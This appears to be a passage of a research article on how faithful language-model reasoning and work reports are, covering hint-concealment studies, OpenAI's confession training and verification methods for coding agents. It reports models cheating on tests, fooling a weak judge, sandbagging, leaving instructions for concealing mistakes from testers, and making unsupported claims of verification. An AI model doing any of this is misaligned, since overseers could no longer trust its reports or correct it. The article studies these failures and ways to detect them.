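In another experiment, Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B partly finished solutions in which he had either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, the model recovered the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% of the time after a replacement. Across all positions, it flagged the wrong value in about a third of cases. The model can continue from a wrong number without working out the right one, so a fabricated result may be less likely to prompt a correction than a missing one. However, the wrong values in this experiment were planted by Madiraju rather than made up by the model.

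Li and colleagues also had three language models judge their chains. Each model read the text with a summary of the internal measurements and named the main kind of mismatch. Their majority verdict agreed with the program's label in only 24% of cases, which the researchers present as evidence that confabulated steps look like ordinary reasoning. But much of the disagreement could arise because each judge gave one label to a whole chain, while the program's headline figures count individual steps, and a single chain can contain dozens.

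### Reasoning that leaves out its real grounds

A chain of thought can also mislead by leaving out what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025. In cases where the model appeared to have relied on the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about Chen and colleagues' work.

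When a model seldom mentions the hints it uses, a reader learns little from a chain that mentions no hint. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 10% of its answers, mentions it a quarter of the time when it does, and never mentions it otherwise. Among chains that don't mention a hint, 7.7% depend on one, compared with 10% of all chains. A statement that the model used the hint is much better evidence, since the model had no obvious reason to make it up.

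The questions may have made concealment unusually easy because, as the same article notes, a model that has received a hint can repeat it without needing a chain of thought to get the answer. In another 2025 study, Arcuschin and colleagues compared a model's responses to contrasting prompts without planting hints, and found that answers could follow biases never mentioned in the reasoning.

Later work suggests that a chain of thought is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in support, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Von Arx. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models settle on an answer before the text reveals it, especially on easier tasks.

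Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the same difference inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it decided whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning and tracked the model's internal representation of safety. The effect lasted for several steps in cases they call hard and soon faded in easy ones. However, they had classed cases as hard or easy by whether inserted errors damaged the model's decisions. One would expect a lasting internal effect in cases chosen because the error mattered, so the result is weak evidence about difficulty itself.

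One finding appears to conflict with this, but it depends on a single task. Li, Yang and colleagues report that written reasoning improved accuracy most on tasks where the timing of the text and the measured commitment agreed least, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 pairs of models and tasks. Without ProsQA, a task that involves finding paths through a network of made-up categories, the correlation is +0.09. Models scored near zero on ProsQA when they had to answer directly and above 94% with a chain of thought, so they clearly needed the reasoning. It is therefore unlikely that they had settled on the answer beforehand, and the early commitment measured on this task may partly result from how it was measured.

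Chains of thought may become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

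## What makes models report honestly what they did and did not check?

If chains of thought become less informative, developers need other ways to find out what a model did and what it checked. They can train the model to report its work honestly, remind it of evidence it has already seen, or require a record for each claim.

### A separate output for admissions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of the first approach. After the model answers the user, it receives a system message (an instruction from the developer rather than the user) requesting a confession, OpenAI's term for a report on that answer. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

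The reward for the main answer still depends on correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. A separate reward model scores only the confession, based on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how fully the confession covers uncertainties. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewarded honest self-assessment, but it combined that reward with the score for the proof.

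Rewarding the confession separately from the task matters because a model would otherwise lose points by admitting a fault. Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and earned one point. A judge then gives it another point if it accepts the model's confession, which happens for 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. The model averages 1.9 points in total if it admits the cheating and 1.5 if it denies it. If admitting also lost it the task point, it would average only 0.9 by admitting, and training would teach it to deny.

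According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained confessions in 25% of episodes. In those episodes, the model did the task, but training rewarded only its confession. The newsletter warns that the method could stop working if developers used confessions to train away the behavior they reveal, because this would favor models that hide misbehavior as well as models that behave.

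In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure, then labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making the counts match. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this requirement. The Decoder describes another example, in which a model passed programming tests by manipulating a timer and then reported that it had done so.

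### Is telling the truth easier than fooling the judge?

The judge has no answer key showing whether the model followed its instructions, so the model might learn to fool this judge too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming task on which a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on the task. But a model that has cheated can show the judge exactly how, and the judge only has to check that one fault. Honesty earns more reward whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, even if it accepts false denials 50% of the time.

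OpenAI tested the argument by training a model on word-count tasks, with a weaker model judging both its answers and its confessions. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false labels. The answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

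Word counts are a favorable example for the argument, because even a judge that counts badly can check one sentence the confession points to. The condition v > d is harder to meet when a fault has no quick proof, as with a subtle misreading of a contract. A denial is also as hard to check as the answer. A judge that readily accepts admissions gives the model a reason to confess to faults it doesn't have.

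### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it hallucinate, cheat, scheme or break instructions. On average, the model disobeyed without confessing in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehavior went unconfessed. A model that misbehaved 40% of the time would have concealed 11% of its misbehavior, and one that misbehaved 10% of the time would have concealed 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior in 11 of 12 evaluations.

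The article also gives a breakdown for five hallucination tests. The shares add up to 95.3%, and the article does not account for the rest.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but 22% of its confessions were false alarms. The model's reports are still informative, since about 44% of all the answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 6% of those without a confession.

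The model showed some of this honesty before the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because it usually gave a correct account already. When it had misbehaved, it often reported being unsure before training, and training made it more likely to report that it had failed a requirement.

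The results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it truthfully admitted to submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, which was what the test was looking for.

None of this shows that the main answers became more honest. OpenAI's post gives no figure for any such improvement and states that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. In the word-count experiment, the answers became more misleading as the confessions improved. Users therefore benefit only if the developer requests confessions and either displays them or acts on them.

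### Errors the model doesn't know about

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, they were nearly always confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because they hadn't noticed their mistake. This offers some reassurance that the models weren't being deceptive, but confessions can't reveal errors in a work report that the agent itself believed, as may have happened with the database tables.

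The finding also concerns only one model, from 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a later disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, often left instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes from testers. This makes it less safe to assume that a newer model is confused when it omits something, though it does not show that confession training would fail on Sol.

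A confession can also miss a problem that its fixed format doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues expect a chain of thought to be better at revealing such problems. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read chains of thought, although those tests mostly measured the influence of hints and biases, not wrongdoing. Confessions did work when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they could become more useful if reasoning becomes harder to read.

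OpenAI describes the experiment as a proof of concept that used little computation and data. Li et al. (2026) later tested a related method in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the model answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then truthfully reports whether it lied. When questioned about hidden objectives, the trained models revealed them with an F1 score of 0.98, while the untrained baseline lied and scored 0. These results concern facts the model knew and concealed, so they don't address errors the model didn't notice. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) report that the method also makes models give more wrong answers to factual questions similar to those in the training.

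Because the judge needs no answer key, Barak and colleagues propose adding confession training to all the reinforcement learning tasks OpenAI uses to train its products. In January 2026 this was a plan for further work and did not describe how OpenAI trained its released models.

### Reminding an agent of what it has seen

Developers can also try to improve reports without retraining the model, by changing the text it is given while it works. In the experiments described earlier, an instruction to verify each step made one small model more accurate and another less accurate. Those experiments did not measure whether the models reported their checks honestly.

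In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related remedy, reminding agents of evidence they have already collected. They gave coding agents solvable repair tasks but introduced faults into the environment, such as read-only source code. An agent could finish by stating whether it had verified the result and, if not, why.

In the main study, eight models almost always collected enough evidence to see that only outside help could fix a lasting fault, but a third of these runs continued until they reached a limit, usually 80 steps. The researchers then added a tool for sending a human a structured request for help and told the models when to use it. The share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share of final reports that named the fault and cited matching output rose by 37.7 percentage points.

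The tickets were less reliable about the agents' own work than about the fault. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, found that nearly all described the fault fully, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished, verified and left undone. The researchers did not test whether human readers would agree with its judgments.

Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the ticket tool, so Chen and colleagues tested reminders on this model. A monitoring program checked for patterns in the agent's actions and their results, such as a denied edit, a listing that showed the file belonged to the administrator, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. When the program found one, it listed the observations for the agent, prompted the agent to consider what useful work remained, and offered a ticket template with the recorded errors and attempts filled in.

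The experiment covered 102 tasks with five faults each, giving 510 runs with reminders and 510 without. If an agent filed a ticket, a script repaired the environment once and the agent resumed work. The researchers counted a claim of verification as unsupported unless a relevant check of the delivered code, run after the last change, backed it.

| Runs out of 510 | Without reminders | With reminders |
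|---|---|---|
| Agent asked for help | 83 | 217 |
| Unsupported claim of verification in the first phase, before any repair of the environment | 13 | 5 |
| Unsupported claim of verification over the whole run | 22 | 32 |
| Task solved by the end | 39 | 111 |

The reminders nearly tripled the number of solved tasks, but the experiment does not show that they made claims of verification more reliable. Unsupported claims fell in the first phase (p = 0.035) but rose over the whole run, though the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). Chen and colleagues did not adjust either p-value for multiple comparisons.

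The reversal probably occurred because an agent that asks for help stops without claiming success, then gets a working environment and another chance to make the claim. Subtracting the first-phase claims from the totals leaves 9 claims in the 83 resumed runs without reminders (11%) and 27 in the 217 with them (12%). The reminders apparently led more agents into the resumed phase without making them more careful there.

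The labels are also uncertain. One Codex assistant, an AI coding tool from OpenAI, reviewed the records and could see the study's aggregate results. No independent people labeled the claims without seeing those results. The counts are so small that a few wrong labels could create or remove the first-phase difference. The experiment also used only one model, and it tested the reminder and the template together, so it can't separate their effects.

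Reviewing bare claims is slow. Across the main study, agents declared their work verified 5,674 times, but the researchers had settled only 54 of these claims, 37 as supported and 17 as contradicted. The contradicted share of all the claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3%, if the rest were all true, to 99.35%, if they were all false.

### Claims that point to a record

An agent's report is easier to review if each claim links to the command, output or file that supports it. For example, the agent could write that the login tests passed after its last edit, rather than "login works", and link to the command and its output. A program can then check that the command is in the log, that the output contains the reported result, and that the code has not changed since the tests ran. It does the last check by comparing digests, which are short fingerprints computed from file contents.

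Chen and colleagues applied this kind of standard to tickets in which an agent asks for help. Every quoted error had to appear in earlier output, and every claimed attempt had to match an action in the log. The agent also needed enough evidence to justify asking. None of the 510 runs without reminders produced a ticket that met the whole standard, while 108 of the runs with reminders did. Much of the gain may come from the template, which copied errors and attempts from the log. This is still useful, because a model can't invent the parts of a report that a program fills in.

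Links of this kind would have exposed several of the false reports described earlier. In Transluce's tests, o3 could not have linked to a log of the program it falsely claimed to have run on a MacBook. Comparing digests would have caught the agents in *AgentSWE* that vouched for untested final versions. Neither check requires the model to know or admit that its claim is false.

But a citation can link to a real page that provides no independent evidence. Engadget reports that an unreleased OpenAI agent correctly found the names of large lakes but couldn't provide the browser citation that the task required. It then uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that page.

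### A passed check that supports the wrong conclusion

An agent can produce misleading evidence without meaning to. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a repair to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold output briefly before sending it, and calling `flush` should send it at once. In Django, calling `flush` on a certain output wrapper did not pass the call on to the output it wrapped.

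The official test writes "Working...", calls `flush`, writes "OK", and then checks whether anything flushed the underlying output. Qwen3-Coder-30B left the `flush` call ineffective but changed `write` to flush the output every time, so the two writes satisfied the test. Gao then ran a stricter test that cleared the record after the write and called `flush` alone.

| Version of the code | Official test | `flush` called alone | Output that can write but not flush |
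|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Official repair | Passes | Works | Works |
| Qwen's repair | Passes | Fails | Breaks |
| Repair by Devstral, another open model | Passes | Works | Works |

Qwen claimed to have fixed the problem, but it had not, and its repair broke a kind of output that had worked before. A report linked to the passing test would still have been accurate about the command, the result and the version of the code. Qwen's repair and Devstral's get the same result on the official test, so a reviewer can't distinguish between them using that result alone.

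For each piece of evidence, Gao therefore records not just the test's name and result but also the exact code, the check, the phase of the run, the operation in question and the event that satisfied the check. For Qwen's repair, the event would show that the flush came from a write, but someone would still have to know that the claim is about the explicit call.

Sometimes the record contradicts the claim. Devstral claimed to have fixed another Django problem, but its edit had broken a function that the test runner needed. The runner crashed before reaching either requested test, so the results were unknown. A program that accepts only claims backed by recorded test passes would reject this one without judging the code.

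Models also make mistakes when they describe evidence. In a separate experiment, Gao had two models report the results of 16 checks, sometimes with part of the record missing. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 27 of those responses (22%) described the evidence inaccurately. Of these, 16 misreported facts and the other 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. Gao used small open models and selected cases, so the results show how such errors arise but not how common they are among leading agents.

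### Which remedy catches which false claim?

The three remedies depend on different information, so a claim that gets past one may not get past another.

| Remedy | What it needs to know | Main costs | False claims it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | The model must know what it did wrong, and the judge must be able to check an admission | Extra training, a second output for each answer, and time spent on false alarms | Cheating, skipped work and broken instructions that the model knows about |
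| Reminder of evidence | A program must recognize the fault from the agent's actions and their results | Writing and testing rules for each kind of fault | Claims that ignore evidence the agent has already seen, if someone anticipated the fault |
| Report linked to evidence | A program must have the log and file versions, and a reviewer must know what the claim requires | Storing records, repeating checks after the last edit, and judging whether each check fits its claim | Invented actions, misquoted results and checks of an older version |

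Confessions are the only one of these remedies that can cover work without an external record, such as a calculation that a model reports having done internally. They can also reveal why a model did something, though the sandbagging test shows that a confession may omit the reason. Linked evidence works better for mistakes that the model hasn't detected. When an agent reported 14 pending tasks instead of 10, a link to the task list would have let a program find the error. A reminder comes before the agent writes its report, so it can also change the work, as the rise in solved tasks shows.

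Developers could combine these methods. OpenAI's judge already rewards confessions that cite evidence, and a program could compare those citations with a log. A reviewer could also use the list of requirements in a confession to see which claims still lack a check. A detector such as FaithDetector could use the same log to test claims that have no link.

Qwen's repair would probably have passed all three. Nothing suggests that the model had detected that its `flush` call still failed, the environment had no fault to trigger a reminder, and the recorded test had passed on the final code. Catching the error required a new test, which Gao could write only after working out what the repair was supposed to do. Without such a test, an agent can still accurately report that the official test passed and that it did not test `flush` separately.
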